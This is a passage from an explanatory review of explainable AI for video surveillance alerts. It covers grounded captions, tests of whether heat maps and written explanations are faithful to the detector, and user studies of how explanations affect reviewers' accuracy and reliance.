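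The vision-language model that writes the description also classifies the event as normal or abnormal. Asres and colleagues suggest comparing this classification with the detector's to spot inconsistencies. If the detector has raised an alert but the vision-language model classifies the event as normal, the operator should see that the two results conflict. A display that shows only a confident description would hide the conflict.

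Masking makes some explanations much worse. On XD-Violence, a collection of violent scenes, the F1 score for categories, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.68 to 0.63. The drop was larger for the heat maps, which the team tested on AI-generated surveillance pictures of people with weapons. Their average precision fell from 0.57 to 0.32 for guns and from 0.59 to 0.38 for knives, partly because the masking software often covered weapons held against the body. When the team switched to software that they could tell to leave guns, knives and bags visible, average precision recovered to 0.43 for guns and 0.58 for knives. This works only for objects that someone has listed, and the model cannot describe a weapon that the mask hides.

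### Which man, and which bag?

*Instance-Aligned Captions for Explainable Video Anomaly Detection* (Song, Joo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a correct description that doesn't help. The thief is described as "an old man in a white shirt", but more than one person in the picture fits. The remedy is grounding, which links each part of a text to a particular region and time in the video.

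Suppose an operator receives the alert "A man is taking a bag", and the clip shows three men in dark jackets beside a bench. Man A puts down a black bag at 14:02:10. Man B picks up his own rucksack at 14:02:40, and man C lifts the black bag at 14:02:50. The alert fits both B and C. If the operator notices B first, she sees a man collecting his own rucksack and dismisses the alert.

A grounded version would be "Man C lifts the black bag that man A put down", with each part linked to the video:

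| Part of the sentence | What the display attaches | What the operator can check |
|---|---|---|
| "Man C" | His outline throughout the clip | The outline stays on one man and never jumps to A or B |
| "lifts the black bag" | Outlines of his hand and the bag at 14:02:50 | He picks up the bag and does not just pass in front of it |
| "that man A put down" | Outlines of A and the bag at 14:02:10 | It is the same bag, and A brought it |

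Each part can now turn out to be wrong separately. If the outline jumped from A to C as the two men crossed, the person lifting the bag may be A, collecting his own property. If C only walked past in front of the bag, a test such as CReLeRI's contact check might have caught the error before the alert went out. Grounding can't always settle whether a word like "steals" is accurate, because that depends on whether A agreed to let C take the bag, which the picture may not show. Like CReLeRI's outlines, these outlines show what the sentence refers to, not what led to the alert.

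Song and colleagues produced grounded descriptions for eight existing video collections, for use in testing other researchers' systems. Annotators marked the people and objects involved and labelled each as a perpetrator or as a victim or target. SAM 2, an earlier version of SAM 3, tracked their outlines through the video. A vision-language model then described the appearance and movement of each one separately, producing 3,445 descriptions in total. Because a model wrote the text that other systems are tested against, some of its errors may have become part of the standard.

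The team then tested existing models on both text and outlines. GPT-4o-mini, a language model, scored how well each text matched the reference, and IoU measured how well the outlines matched. The joint score is the harmonic mean of the two:

joint score = 2 × text score × IoU / (text score + IoU)

The harmonic mean of the text score and the IoU stays low if either is low. With a text score of 10 and an IoU of 40%, it is 2 × 10 × 40 / 50 = 16, while the ordinary average would be 25. On driving videos, VideoGLaMM, which writes text and draws outlines in one model, often found the right thing but described it wrongly, with an IoU of 42% and a text score of only 3.7.

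The combination of Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, and SAM 2 had the best results overall, but its joint score on UCF-Crime was only 17. On one small set of pedestrian videos, it wrongly named an average of 9.5 people or objects per video as part of the event, often marking nearly everything in view.

The same combination did much worse on victims and targets than on perpetrators, with a text score of 4.7 compared with 25.9 and an IoU of 8% compared with 37%. Song and colleagues attribute this to the victims' less noticeable movements. In the platform example, the victim is man A, who only put down a bag. If the system leaves him out, the explanation describes only a man lifting a bag, and the operator has no outline from which to see that someone is missing.

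Outlines are even more important in masked footage like XAVAD's, where everyone is the same solid colour and reviewers can't use descriptions of clothing to tell people apart.

### Specific, fluent and wrong

In May 2026, press reports on home cameras that write their own alerts included a case in which the software had described brake lights as a house fire. That description included the source of the light, a building and a danger, when the picture may have shown only something bright and red. A fire alert could make the owner call the fire brigade before looking at the video, whereas an alert about movement would have given them a reason to look.

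Every added detail is one more thing that can be wrong, but readers may take such detail as a sign that the software has identified something clearly. The sentence reads just as smoothly whether or not the details are right. An outline around the light would have helped the owner see at a glance that it was on a vehicle. The software could also describe what is visible before interpreting it, for example "bright red lights, possibly a fire". LATERN's instructions for its summaries similarly require the model to stick to what is clearly visible and to state any uncertainty, but Piehl and Ye acknowledge that the model may still invent details.

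Reviewers can miss some errors even when they check the video carefully. In one of O-VAD's tests, a tool bent while pressing a stuck button. The report correctly described the bending but attributed it to excessive force instead of the stuck button. In another, a magnet fell because it had lost its magnetism, but the report described crushing and dropping. A reviewer who opened the cited frames would find the bent tool where the report placed it, and might then accept the wrong explanation too. Displays should therefore show the observation and the cause separately, with frames attached to the observation and the cause marked as a guess. Other experiments, which use deceptive video assistants, address how often people accept wrong text.

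### How the researchers judged the text

| Work | Judge | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LATERN | Human raters | Choose the best description of each of 200 events | 80.5% chose the account of the whole event |
| LATERN | A language model | Guess the type of event from the text alone | 27.9% correct |
| Instance-aligned captions | GPT-4o-mini | Compare the text with a reference description | 25.9 for perpetrators and 4.7 for victims, with Qwen3-VL and SAM 2 |
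| O-VAD | A language model | Decide whether the named fault matches the true one | 0.60, against 0.58 for GPT-5 alone |
| XAVAD | BERTScore, a measure of similar meaning | Compare the text with a reference description | At best 0.42 before masking |

Piehl and Ye's raters saw frames from the event and chose between LATERN's account and three alternatives made from the explanations of single segments. They were told to prefer complete descriptions that were faithful to the visible evidence. This is faithfulness to the video, not to the model, so a rater could rightly prefer an accurate account that had nothing to do with why the event was flagged.

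LATERN's accounts were also short, averaging 46.6 tokens (words or parts of words), against 68.9 for the explanation of the highest-scoring segment. Shorter accounts save reading time, but they may leave out important details, such as the victim. The test with the language model partly checks for such omissions. The model chose the wrong type of event in more than 70% of cases, but random guessing among the 13 types would be wrong about 92% of the time, so the accounts did contain useful information. Some of the model's errors may come from categories that are hard to separate, such as stealing, robbery and shoplifting.

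Scoring explanations by their similarity to a reference text can be badly misleading. When Yuan and colleagues removed the notes on objects from O-VAD, it described everything in the videos of sticky rollers as normal and missed every fault, yet the similarity between its output and the correct labels rose from 0.69 to 0.92. They conclude that measures of text quality are not enough on their own. With XAVAD, the problem is that the reference texts mention men, women and the colours of clothes, details that the system hides on purpose. It loses points for omitting them, so the drop of roughly 2% to 7% after masking partly reflects the privacy protection working as intended.

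Yuan and colleagues also asked five graduate researchers with experience in industrial vision or robotics to rate reports from O-VAD and two other systems on ten videos. The researchers used five-point scales and did not know which system had produced each report. The sample is small, but a bigger limitation for video review is that the researchers watched each video before reading the reports, so they already had their own idea of what had happened. An operator often reads the alert first, and it may influence what she looks for in the video.

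None of these measures records whether anyone accepted or rejected an alert. In the earlier example of 109 alerts, suppose written explanations led operators to accept all 9 true alerts but also 60 of the 100 false ones. The operators might still rate the text as clear, complete and helpful. To find out whether the text helped, researchers would have to show people true and false alerts, with and without it, and count how many of each kind they accepted.

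## Testing whether an explanation is true to the detector

Nobody knows in advance which pixels a detector used, so there is no correct heat map to compare a new one with. Researchers therefore test maps indirectly. They remove the pixels that a map marks as important and see whether the detection fails, check whether the hottest point lies on the object, or scramble the network and see whether the map changes. A poor map can pass any one of these tests, and a faithful map can fail some of them. Other studies ask people which map they prefer, but this doesn't measure whether a map is true to the detector.

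### Deleting and inserting pixels

If a map is right about which pixels matter, removing the hottest ones first should make the detection fail quickly. Petsiuk and colleagues used this deletion test for RISE and later adapted it to detections for D-RISE. The software removes the pixels in n equal steps and runs the detector after each one. It then compares the original detection t with every candidate j that the detector still produces, using D-RISE's similarity measure s, and keeps the best match:

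hₖ = maxⱼ s(t, j) after step k

The deletion score is the area under the curve of h against the share of pixels removed:

deletion = (1/n) × Σₖ₌₁ⁿ (hₖ₋₁ + hₖ) / 2

A low score is good. The insertion test starts from a blurred picture, restores the hottest pixels first and computes the same area, so a high score is good.

Here are invented curves for one suitcase detection, with five steps:

| Share of pixels removed | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | Deletion score |
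|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Map B | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.43 |
| Random order | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.14 |

For map A, the averages of neighbouring values are 0.60, 0.20, 0.075, 0.025 and 0. Their sum is 0.90, and 0.90 / 5 = 0.18. Map A is clearly better than map B, but removing pixels in random order scores better still. Without the last row, 0.18 would look like a success. Random removal can score better because a network may fail when pixels are missing all over a picture, even if it would still work with one corner missing.

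Something similar may have happened in the D-RISE tests. Petsiuk and colleagues found that plain gradient maps could not single out one detection in a group. Yet those maps had a deletion score of 0.046, almost as good as D-RISE's 0.044. Gradient maps tend to be grainy, so deleting their highest-scoring pixels may also have left specks. The insertion test showed a clearer difference, with scores of 0.56 for D-RISE and 0.46 for gradient maps.

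A detector's score may fall just because a picture with holes in it looks strange. Restored pixels can also create false evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of an oval patch on a plain background, which a classifier may take for a balloon. They therefore start the insertion test from a blurred picture, to avoid creating sharp edges. In the deletion test, they fill the holes with a constant colour, because a good classifier can often guess what a small blurred patch contained. Scores from papers that fill the holes differently are not comparable.

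Insertion can fail in the opposite way. *Kinematic Causal Attribution* (2026) examines networks that recognise events from moving clouds of 3D points. It reports that restoring points in random order gave an insertion score of 0.920, since a thin scatter of points was enough for these networks. A high insertion score is therefore little evidence of a good explanation for these networks, so the paper relies mainly on deletion. But deletion favours explanations that are themselves based on deletion. A simple method that ranks regions by the effect of deleting them had a deletion score of 0.233, where lower is better. One of the paper's own two estimators did worse, at 0.256, and the other did better, at 0.179. The same caution applies when a deletion test compares D-RISE, which hides parts of the picture to make its maps, with methods based on gradients or attention.

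Anyone testing a detector also has to choose which output to follow as boxes move and vanish. In DExT, Padmanabhan and colleagues do this in two ways. One setting follows the same raw box throughout, even when its score is close to zero. The other searches the final list of detections for a box of the same class with an IoU above 0.9, and counts the class score as zero if there is none. In one demonstration, after the software removed the top 80% of pixels, the final list was empty but the raw box remained, with a score of 0.003. The final list is closer to what an operator would see.

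The choice of test can reverse how explanation methods rank. With Faster R-CNN, guided backpropagation ranked last of four methods in a test that deleted pixels and tracked the class score of the raw box, but first in one that inserted pixels and tracked the final list of detections. A supplier who quotes a single deletion or insertion score may have picked the one that favors the product.

### The pointing game

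The pointing game checks whether the hottest point of a map falls on the object, as marked by people:

accuracy = hits / (hits + misses)

D-RISE scored 97% when a hit meant landing inside the box people had drawn and 85% when it meant landing inside the object's exact outline. Gradient maps scored 73% and 52%, respectively. The test is easy to run and reveals when a map points to the wrong suitcase, as in the earlier experiment with identical batteries.

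The pointing game assumes that the detector relied on the object. Petsiuk and colleagues trained a detector to associate fire hydrants with a coloured dot. If that detector found a hydrant because of a dot elsewhere in the scene, a map that correctly highlighted the dot would count as a miss, while a map that highlighted the hydrant and hid the real cause would count as a hit. Painting a red spot in the middle of every box, without using the network at all, could score nearly 100% on correct detections. The game also requires a real object, so it cannot test the map for a false alert.

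Planting the cause, as in the hydrant experiment, avoids this problem. In another of the team's examples, a detector trained with yellow dots on stop signs was given a picture containing a dot. It correctly detected a red stop sign but wrongly reported a blue sign below it as a second stop sign. The D-RISE map highlighted the dot for the false detection but not for the true one, so it was not simply highlighting any dot in the picture (Petsiuk and colleagues show both maps in their supplement). Still, a bright dot is easier to find than most real causes, such as a faint shadow under a bench.

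### Scrambling the network

A map that reflects what a network has learned should change when the learning is gone. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this on image classifiers. They replaced the network's weights, the numbers it had learned in training, with random ones, starting at the output and working back towards the input. After each stage they compared the new map with the original:

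similarity = SSIM(map from trained weights, map from random weights)

SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares the local patterns in two pictures and is 1 if they are identical. A low value is good here. The team also used other measures, including rank correlation, which measures how similarly two maps rank the pixels.

Guided backpropagation's maps hardly changed, no matter how much of the network the team randomised. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines shapes without any training. The maps from ordinary gradients and Grad-CAM did change. Integrated gradients was harder to judge, because the outline of a bird remained visible after the team had randomised several blocks of the network. The method multiplies gradients by pixel values, so the picture shows through. The signs of the values had changed, however. The rank correlation fell to zero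 almost at once when the team included the signs, but stayed high when they ignored them. A display that colours only the strength of an influence would hide this change from a reviewer.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them. If a map looks the same for this network as for one trained on correct labels, it cannot explain how the network connects pictures with labels. Guided backpropagation maps still highlighted plausible parts of handwritten digits.

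Results for classifiers do not fully apply to detectors. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) applied both tests to gradient-based maps. For the weight test, they combined four methods with three detectors and scored by eye how much the maps for 15 detections changed, with higher scores for greater change. Their criteria included texture and whether the map still marked only the object.

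| Detector | Guided backpropagation, with or without SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients, with or without SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

The results depended more on the detector than on the explanation method. With Faster R-CNN, the guided backpropagation maps kept their checkerboard pattern even when every weight was random. Yet guided backpropagation ranked best overall for Faster R-CNN in DExT's deletion and insertion tests. A buyer who saw only those rankings would choose the map that depends least on what the detector has learned.

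The line between a pass and a fail is less clear. In the paper's results section, all the methods pass the weight test, but according to its conclusion, only EfficientDet-D0 passes both tests. The label test used only SSD, on sonar images of underwater rubbish. Every method's maps changed, though for some objects only in strength and texture. Display software that stretches the colours would hide a difference in strength.

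Petsiuk and colleagues report that D-RISE's maps became unintelligible when the detector had random weights, but they give no similarity figures. This result is necessary, but it doesn't show that the maps were right beforehand, because meaningless noise would also pass if it varied with the weights. The test is best for ruling methods out, though even that use is somewhat disputed, since Padmanabhan and colleagues cite a revised version of the test that guided backpropagation passes.

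### Asking people which map looks better

To test whether D-RISE's maps inspire trust, Petsiuk and colleagues made maps for YOLOv3 and for YOLOv3-Tiny, a smaller and much less accurate version. They chose 242 objects that both detectors had found correctly, so that participants could not tell the detectors apart by their mistakes. For each object, five of the 32 participants, all online workers, saw both maps and rated on a five-point scale which was more reasonable. Participants preferred YOLOv3's map in 50.2% of responses, YOLOv3-Tiny's in 27.4%, and neither in 22.4%.

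This suggests that the maps contain some information about a detector's quality. It is weak evidence that they are faithful, because a better detector might not use evidence that people find more reasonable. Every detection was also correct, so nobody had to spot an error.

The DExT study asked 52 people, including researchers, engineers, students and office secretaries, to compare explanation methods. In seven questions, each participant saw two maps for the same detection, labelled "Robot A" and "Robot B", and rated how much better one was than the other. Three more questions concerned ways of showing several objects at once. The pictures came from a set of 50. DExT treated each answer as a game between two methods and ranked the methods with Elo ratings, the chess system in which beating a highly rated opponent earns more points.

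| Detector | Method people ranked first | Method with the best automatic rank |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | Guided backpropagation with SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad |
| SSD | Guided backpropagation with SmoothGrad | Guided backpropagation with SmoothGrad |
| Faster R-CNN | Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad | Guided backpropagation |

Padmanabhan and colleagues call the human and automatic rankings consistent. That is fair for all three detectors taken together, where guided backpropagation with SmoothGrad came first in both rankings. For individual detectors, the two rankings had the same winner only for SSD, and people's favourite for Faster R-CNN came third of four in the automatic ranking. The human rankings are also rough because they rest on 364 comparisons (seven from each of 52 people), or about 20 for each pair of methods on each detector.

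Preferences measure plausibility because participants see the picture and the map but don't know what the detector used, so they can only compare the map with what they would have looked at themselves. DExT strengthened this tendency by asking participants which map was more understandable and meaningful, and by describing an example with marks outside the object as "highly noisy". A faithful map that highlighted the dot beside a hydrant would have done badly under those instructions. Padmanabhan and colleagues acknowledge that the choice is subjective and need not match the pixels that influenced the detector.

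### Counting the explanations that mislead

Stropeni and colleagues asked a more useful question about CONVAD, their concept-based system for finding defects in photographs of products. They compared it with Anomaly-OV and AnomalyGPT, two systems that explain defects in text. Thirty-two graduate students and researchers gave 582 responses. For each response, they saw a product, the system's prediction and explanation, and, for CONVAD and AnomalyGPT, a heat map. They then said whether the prediction seemed correct (yes, no or unsure) and whether the explanation was helpful (yes, partly or no).

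Stropeni and colleagues combine the two answers with the truth, which participants did not see:

- An explanation is effective if the person finds it at least partly helpful and judges the prediction correctly.
- It is misleading if the person finds it at least partly helpful and judges the prediction wrongly.
- It is useless if the person finds it unhelpful or is unsure about the prediction.

| System | Effective | Misleading | Useless |
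|---|---|---|---|
| CONVAD | 73.5% | 3.1% | 23.5% |
| Anomaly-OV | 60.7% | 11.7% | 27.6% |
| AnomalyGPT | 33.2% | 18.4% | 48.4% |

People found 84% of CONVAD's explanations and 82% of Anomaly-OV's at least partly helpful, so helpfulness ratings alone would have hidden most of the difference between the two. The difference is clearer among explanations that weren't useless, of which about 4% were misleading for CONVAD, 16% for Anomaly-OV and 36% for AnomalyGPT.

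The paper describes a misleading explanation as one that convinces the user to trust a wrong prediction (over-reliance), but its formula also counts users who reject a correct one (under-reliance). A study of video alerts should report the two separately.

The comparison also has a weakness that could favour the more accurate system. If people accepted every prediction and called every explanation helpful, a system that is wrong 5% of the time would have a misleading share of 5%, and one that is wrong 20% of the time would have a share of 20%, even if the explanations had no effect. Stropeni and colleagues kept each system's natural mix of right and wrong predictions, and the systems mostly explained different pictures. The study also had no group without explanations, so some people may have judged correctly just by looking at the product.

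The numbers are also small. With responses balanced across three systems, 3.1% is about six responses. The paper reports no significance test for the misleading shares. It does report one for helpfulness, in which CONVAD scored significantly higher than AnomalyGPT but not Anomaly-OV. A fairer study would show the same pictures for every system, with equal numbers of right and wrong predictions. Even then, a good result would not prove that the explanations were faithful.

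### What has to change for video

On video, a test has to check how a map ranks moments as well as pixels. *READ* (2026) runs deletion and insertion at three levels: whole frames, patches within each frame, and all patches in the clip together. A map might do well within frames and still pick the wrong moment, which a single combined score could hide. *READ* also removes evidence in two ways, by replacing it with the average of the clip or by leaving it out of the network's input sequence. If a method wins with only one of these, its advantage may come from how the evidence was removed. The paper subtracts the deletion score from the insertion score, so that higher is better, and includes controls that ignore the content of the video. It also runs a weight-randomisation test and checks whether the map changes when the class to be explained changes.

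Vasu and colleagues test appearance and movement separately. For appearance, they reveal or hide parts of the picture in order of importance while the frames their method rates unimportant stay frozen. For movement, they unfreeze or freeze whole frames in order and track the score for the verb or the action. An ordinary insertion test on the same clip would show how much of the score the whole explanation recovers, but not whether the picture or the movement was responsible.

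Both protocols would need further changes for the suitcase alert. Freezing frames cannot remove a motionless suitcase. Grey frames do remove it, but if the clip is just long enough to satisfy the 60-second rule, any gap that makes the tracker lose the suitcase will cancel the alert, and every moment will look essential. The test should therefore record separately whether each change stops the suitcase detection, the track or the alert. For a false alert, these records would also show which stage went wrong.

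### What has to change for written explanations

A sentence doesn't rank pixels, so there is no order in which to delete them. But it does make claims that someone can test by changing the picture. Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025), in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, automate this in four steps:

1. Ask the model a question about a picture, and record its answer and explanation.
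2. Extract the visible things that the explanation cites.
3. Use image-generation software to change or remove one of them.
4. Ask again, and have a language model score whether the answer and the explanation changed consistently.

Suppose a model flags a picture with the explanation that a man has walked away from a suitcase. The software then paints out the man and runs the model again. If the model flags the edited picture and its explanation still mentions the man, he was probably not the reason for the first flag, and the model may not even have checked that he was there. If the new explanation is that the suitcase stands alone, the new answer is reasonable. The scoring therefore has to consider the explanation as well as the flag.

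Ding and colleagues found substantial gaps in several models on 120 examples. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) extends the approach to 300 tests, some from driving scenes. All the models it evaluated, including strong commercial ones, often failed to respond consistently. It also verifies the edits, which matters because a clumsy edit can leave half a leg or a shadow in the picture, and the model may respond to that. Evidence that occurs twice can mislead this test too, for example if two men walk away from the suitcase and the software removes only one.

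These tests start from what the explanation mentions, so they cannot find an influence that it leaves out. A thorough evaluation also needs tests that start from the picture. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) changes something in the picture, measures the effect on the model's prediction and checks whether the explanation mentions what was changed. A finer version correlates the size of the effect with whether the explanation mentions the change. If covering a shadow lowers the suitcase score from 0.8 to 0.2 and the explanation never mentions a shadow, it has left out the main cause.

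For video, the software would have to remove the man from every frame, along with his shadow and reflection, without making the background flicker. It would then have to run the edited clip through the detector that raised the alert. In systems such as XAVAD, a separate model writes the text, so asking that model twice would test only its consistency.

Randomisation works better on systems like XAVAD, where a developer can scramble the detector alone. Scrambling a language model is uninformative because a model with random weights writes gibberish. If a developer scrambled only XAVAD's detector and ran the explanation software on the same clip, the text would stay exactly the same.

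## Effects on reviewers' accuracy and trust

An explanation can be faithful and still not help its reader. To test whether it helps, researchers have to give people a task, show explanations to only some of them, and compare the two groups' mistakes. Few have done this with video. The two closest experiments used the cooking-video system, which explains its answers with marked segments, scores, and likely combinations of labels. Explanations reduced errors in one experiment and made no measurable difference in the other.

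### Real and mismatched explanations

Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity*, recruited 160 online workers and analysed the results of 156. Each worker answered 20 yes-or-no questions about four cooking videos, such as whether someone cut an orange on a plate. Everyone could play the videos and jump to any point. The workers were in four groups of about 40, which saw:

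- only the videos
- the videos and the system's answers
- the videos, the answers and the system's real explanations
- the videos, the answers and explanations that the system had produced for other questions

The system's answers were the same in the last three groups and correct for 16 of the 20 questions. The team chose questions that would produce this 80% accuracy so that every worker would see the system fail a few times. They also checked that the mismatched explanations did not point to the right moment by chance. Workers saw the correct answer after each response.

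| Comparison | Errors | Time per question |
|---|---|---|
| Real explanations vs answers only | Fewer | Less |
| Real explanations vs no AI | Fewer | Less |
| Mismatched explanations vs answers only | More | Less |
| Mismatched explanations vs no AI | More | No significant difference |
| Mismatched vs real explanations | More | No significant difference |
| Answers only vs no AI | No significant difference | No significant difference |

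A system that was right 80% of the time did not measurably help workers who saw only its answers, probably because they still had to search the video to know whether to believe it. Real explanations made workers faster and more accurate. With mismatched explanations, they were faster than with answers alone but made more mistakes.

Nourani and colleagues think that the mismatched explanations made workers distrust the system and reject its answers even when they were right. They also say that workers may have lost motivation and rushed. A simpler possibility is that workers used the marks under the progress bar to navigate the video. If the question is about cutting a carrot and the marks lead to the sink, a worker who watches only the marked segments will see no carrot and quickly give the wrong answer, "no", whether or not she trusts the system. Real explanations may likewise have helped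 mainly by taking people to the right moment. No group saw the marks without the labels and scores, so the experiment can't separate the effect of navigation from the effect of explanation.

Workers rated the real explanations as more useful than the mismatched ones, but the groups did not differ significantly in how accurate they thought the system was. This is weak evidence against the idea that mismatched explanations destroyed trust, although workers saw the correct answers and could have used them to judge the system's accuracy.

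Afterwards, the three groups that had seen the system's answers tried to predict its answers to 20 new questions about new videos. Neither kind of explanation made a significant difference to how accurately they did this. Real explanations had helped people judge individual answers but had not given them a noticeably better idea of when the system would fail.

The mismatched explanations were also visibly wrong. An unfaithful explanation in a real product is more likely to look right, like the neat heat map of the bench, and might instead lead people to accept wrong answers.

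### What an agreement rate hides

The workers agreed with the system most often when they had real explanations and least often when they had mismatched ones. An agreement rate doesn't show whether people agreed in the right cases, though. Here are two invented workers who each agree with the system on 16 of the 20 questions:

| | Worker A | Worker B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted, out of 16 | 16 | 12 |
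| Wrong answers accepted, out of 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Agreement with the system | 80% | 80% |
| Errors | 0 | 8 |

Nourani and colleagues report agreement over all the questions together, without separating the system's right answers from its wrong ones. But with yes-or-no questions, agreement and errors together contain the missing information. If u is the number of correct answers that a worker rejects (under-reliance) and o is the number of wrong answers that she accepts (over-reliance), then

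errors = u + o

agreements = 16 − u + o

and therefore

u = (16 + errors − agreements) / 2

o = (errors + agreements − 16) / 2

A worker with 6 errors and 14 agreements must have rejected (16 + 6 − 14) / 2 = 4 correct answers and accepted 2 wrong ones. The same calculation works for group averages, with small distortions where the team removed outliers.

Compared with answers alone, mismatched explanations led workers to make more errors and agree with the system less often, which together mean that they rejected more correct answers. Real explanations reduced errors and increased agreement, so workers rejected fewer correct answers. It is unclear whether workers accepted more or fewer wrong answers, because errors and agreement moved in opposite directions. Nourani and colleagues suggest that real explanations helped workers notice when the system was wrong, but these results don't establish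 that. For an operator whose alerts are mostly false, whether explanations help reviewers catch wrong answers matters more than whether they help them accept correct ones.

Some researchers go further and ask what the person thought before seeing the system's answer. Someone who accepts a wrong answer may have given up a correct one of her own, or she may have made the same mistake independently. Raees and Papangelis describe two measures that separate these cases, and about ten of the 22 experiments in their review use them:

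relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after seeing the AI's right answer / all wrong first answers where the AI was right

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept despite the AI's wrong answer / all right first answers where the AI was wrong

In this invented example, a reviewer judges 100 clips, sees the system's answer to each and then decides again. The system is correct on 80 of them.

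| First answer | System's answer | Final answer | Clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 60 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 15 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 5 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 10 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 6 |

Her accuracy rises from 74% (60 + 10 + 4) to 85% (60 + 15 + 10). By the simpler measure, she over-relies on the system in half of the 20 clips it gets wrong, because she ends up with its wrong answer. But in 6 of those 10 clips, she had already made the same mistake on her own. Her relative self-reliance is 10 / (10 + 4) = 71%, so she usually keeps a correct answer when the system contradicts it. Her relative AI reliance is 15 / (15 + 5) = 75%.

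A useful explanation raises both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. If it raises relative AI reliance to 95% but lowers relative self-reliance to 30%, it has mostly made the reviewer defer to the system more. Two of the 22 experiments use a less common approach, labeling each combination by whether the system's influence did good or harm.

None of this works directly for live alerts, where there is no first answer to record. Researchers could show the same clips without alerts to a similar group of people and compare the two groups, but that would show only the average effect, not which people changed their minds because of the alert.

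### Kitchen rules and first impressions

Nourani, Roy and colleagues used a later version of the cooking system for a more open-ended task in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI Systems* (2021). They analysed the results of 110 students, who played inspectors with a week's footage from a restaurant kitchen. The students had to decide whether the staff were following nine rules, such as a limit on how many days they used pineapple, by searching 30 videos for actions, objects and places. The software sorted the videos into matches and non-matches, and the students could open any of them to check.

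Four of the nine rules concerned things the system recognised well, such as carrots, and four concerned things it recognised badly, such as pineapples. The ninth tested whether students were paying attention. About half the students started with the rules about the system's strengths, and the rest started with those about its weaknesses. Only some students in each group saw explanations.

Explanations had no significant effect on errors or time. Students who had them ran fewer searches per rule but weren't measurably faster. Students who began with rules that exposed the system's weaknesses made significantly fewer errors, though the effect was modest, and the order of the rules accounted for about 6% of the variation in errors. Nourani and colleagues attribute this effect to over-reliance, in that students with a good first impression of the system believed its search results too readily.

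But the students who started with the weaknesses underestimated how well the system recognised the things it was good at, and they were less sure of their estimates. A security team that introduces new software by showing its failures might therefore make operators more careful but also lead them to dismiss some alerts they should trust.

Each student then made 12 predictions about whether the system would match a particular video frame to a particular search. Students who had seen explanations were right 59.9% of the time and those who had not were right 60.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Yet students who had seen explanations were significantly more confident in their predictions, and the difference was clearest among those who had seen the system's weaknesses first. The explanations made students feel they understood the system better without improving their understanding,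 which is a good reason not to use confidence ratings as evidence that an explanation works.

*On the Importance of User Backgrounds and Impressions* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2022) is a longer paper about the same experiment, so it is not independent confirmation.

### Why the two experiments differ

The most obvious difference between the experiments is the task. In 2020, each question concerned one video, and the right marked segment could be enough to answer it. In 2021, a student had to turn a rule into searches, then collect and combine evidence from several videos. A good explanation of the results would not help if she searched for the wrong thing. This fits the idea that explanations in the earlier experiment mainly helped people find the right moment. The students in the later experiment also said they used the marked segments more, and found them more helpful, than the labels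 and scores.

Students could also miss the explanations, because the labels and scores appeared only when they opened a video. A student who trusted the list of matches might never see them for a video that the system had got wrong. In the 2020 study, the explanation was on the screen for every question. Workers in that study also learned the correct answer each time, which may have taught them how to read the explanations. The description of the 2021 procedure includes no such feedback.

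The 2021 experiment was also less able to detect a small benefit. With nine rules, a single mistake changes a student's error rate by 11 percentage points, compared with 5 points with 20 questions. A non-significant result doesn't show that explanations had no effect. The participants were also students instead of online workers, and half the main rules targeted weaknesses. Nobody has tested which difference mattered, for example by giving both tasks to the same people.

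Security work includes both kinds of task. An operator who checks whether an alert is correct has a task similar to the 2020 workers'. An analyst who wants to know whether anyone left luggage on the platform during the past week has a task more like the 2021 students', and there is less reason to expect explanations to help her.

### Do first impressions matter in other tasks?

In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction* (2026), Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues questioned how widely the effect of order applies. They ran two experiments with 713 people in total, using blurred photographs of faces instead of video. Each photograph had a box that was supposed to mark the face, and participants had six seconds to confirm it or move it to the right place. Participants believed the box came from a real model, but the researchers had placed it themselves. The paper calls the box an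 explanation because it supposedly shows why the model reported a face, though for an annotator it would simply be a detection to correct.

In the first experiment, 60% of the model's boxes were right. For one group, the share rose from 40% in the first half of the session to 80% in the second. It fell from 80% to 40% for another group and stayed constant for a third. In all three groups, people's final boxes covered about 76% of the face on average. The groups also gave almost identical ratings of the model's accuracy and trustworthiness.

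The order of the errors had its clearest effect on wrong boxes in hard pictures. People who saw most of the errors early ended up with boxes that overlapped the model's by 19%, compared with 24% in the other two groups. Some overlap was unavoidable because half of the wrong boxes covered a quarter of the face. Someone who corrected every wrong box perfectly would still have an average overlap of about 13%. Seeing errors early therefore made people slightly less likely to be misled, an effect in the same direction as in the 2021 experiment.

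In the second experiment, participants completed two sessions and believed that the developers had updated the model in between. The quality of the first session did not significantly affect how much they agreed with the model in the second. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people may reset their expectations when they hear of an update.

The students in the 2021 kitchen experiment chose what to inspect and could not correct the system. They also had a stronger reason to rely on the software than people checking face detections. A person can usually see whether a box contains a face, but a student would have had to watch a lot of video to check the system's non-matches properly. First impressions may matter more when checking takes longer. Changing the order of the kitchen rules also changed when students worked on the hard ones, so practice or tiredness could have contributed to the difference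 in errors.

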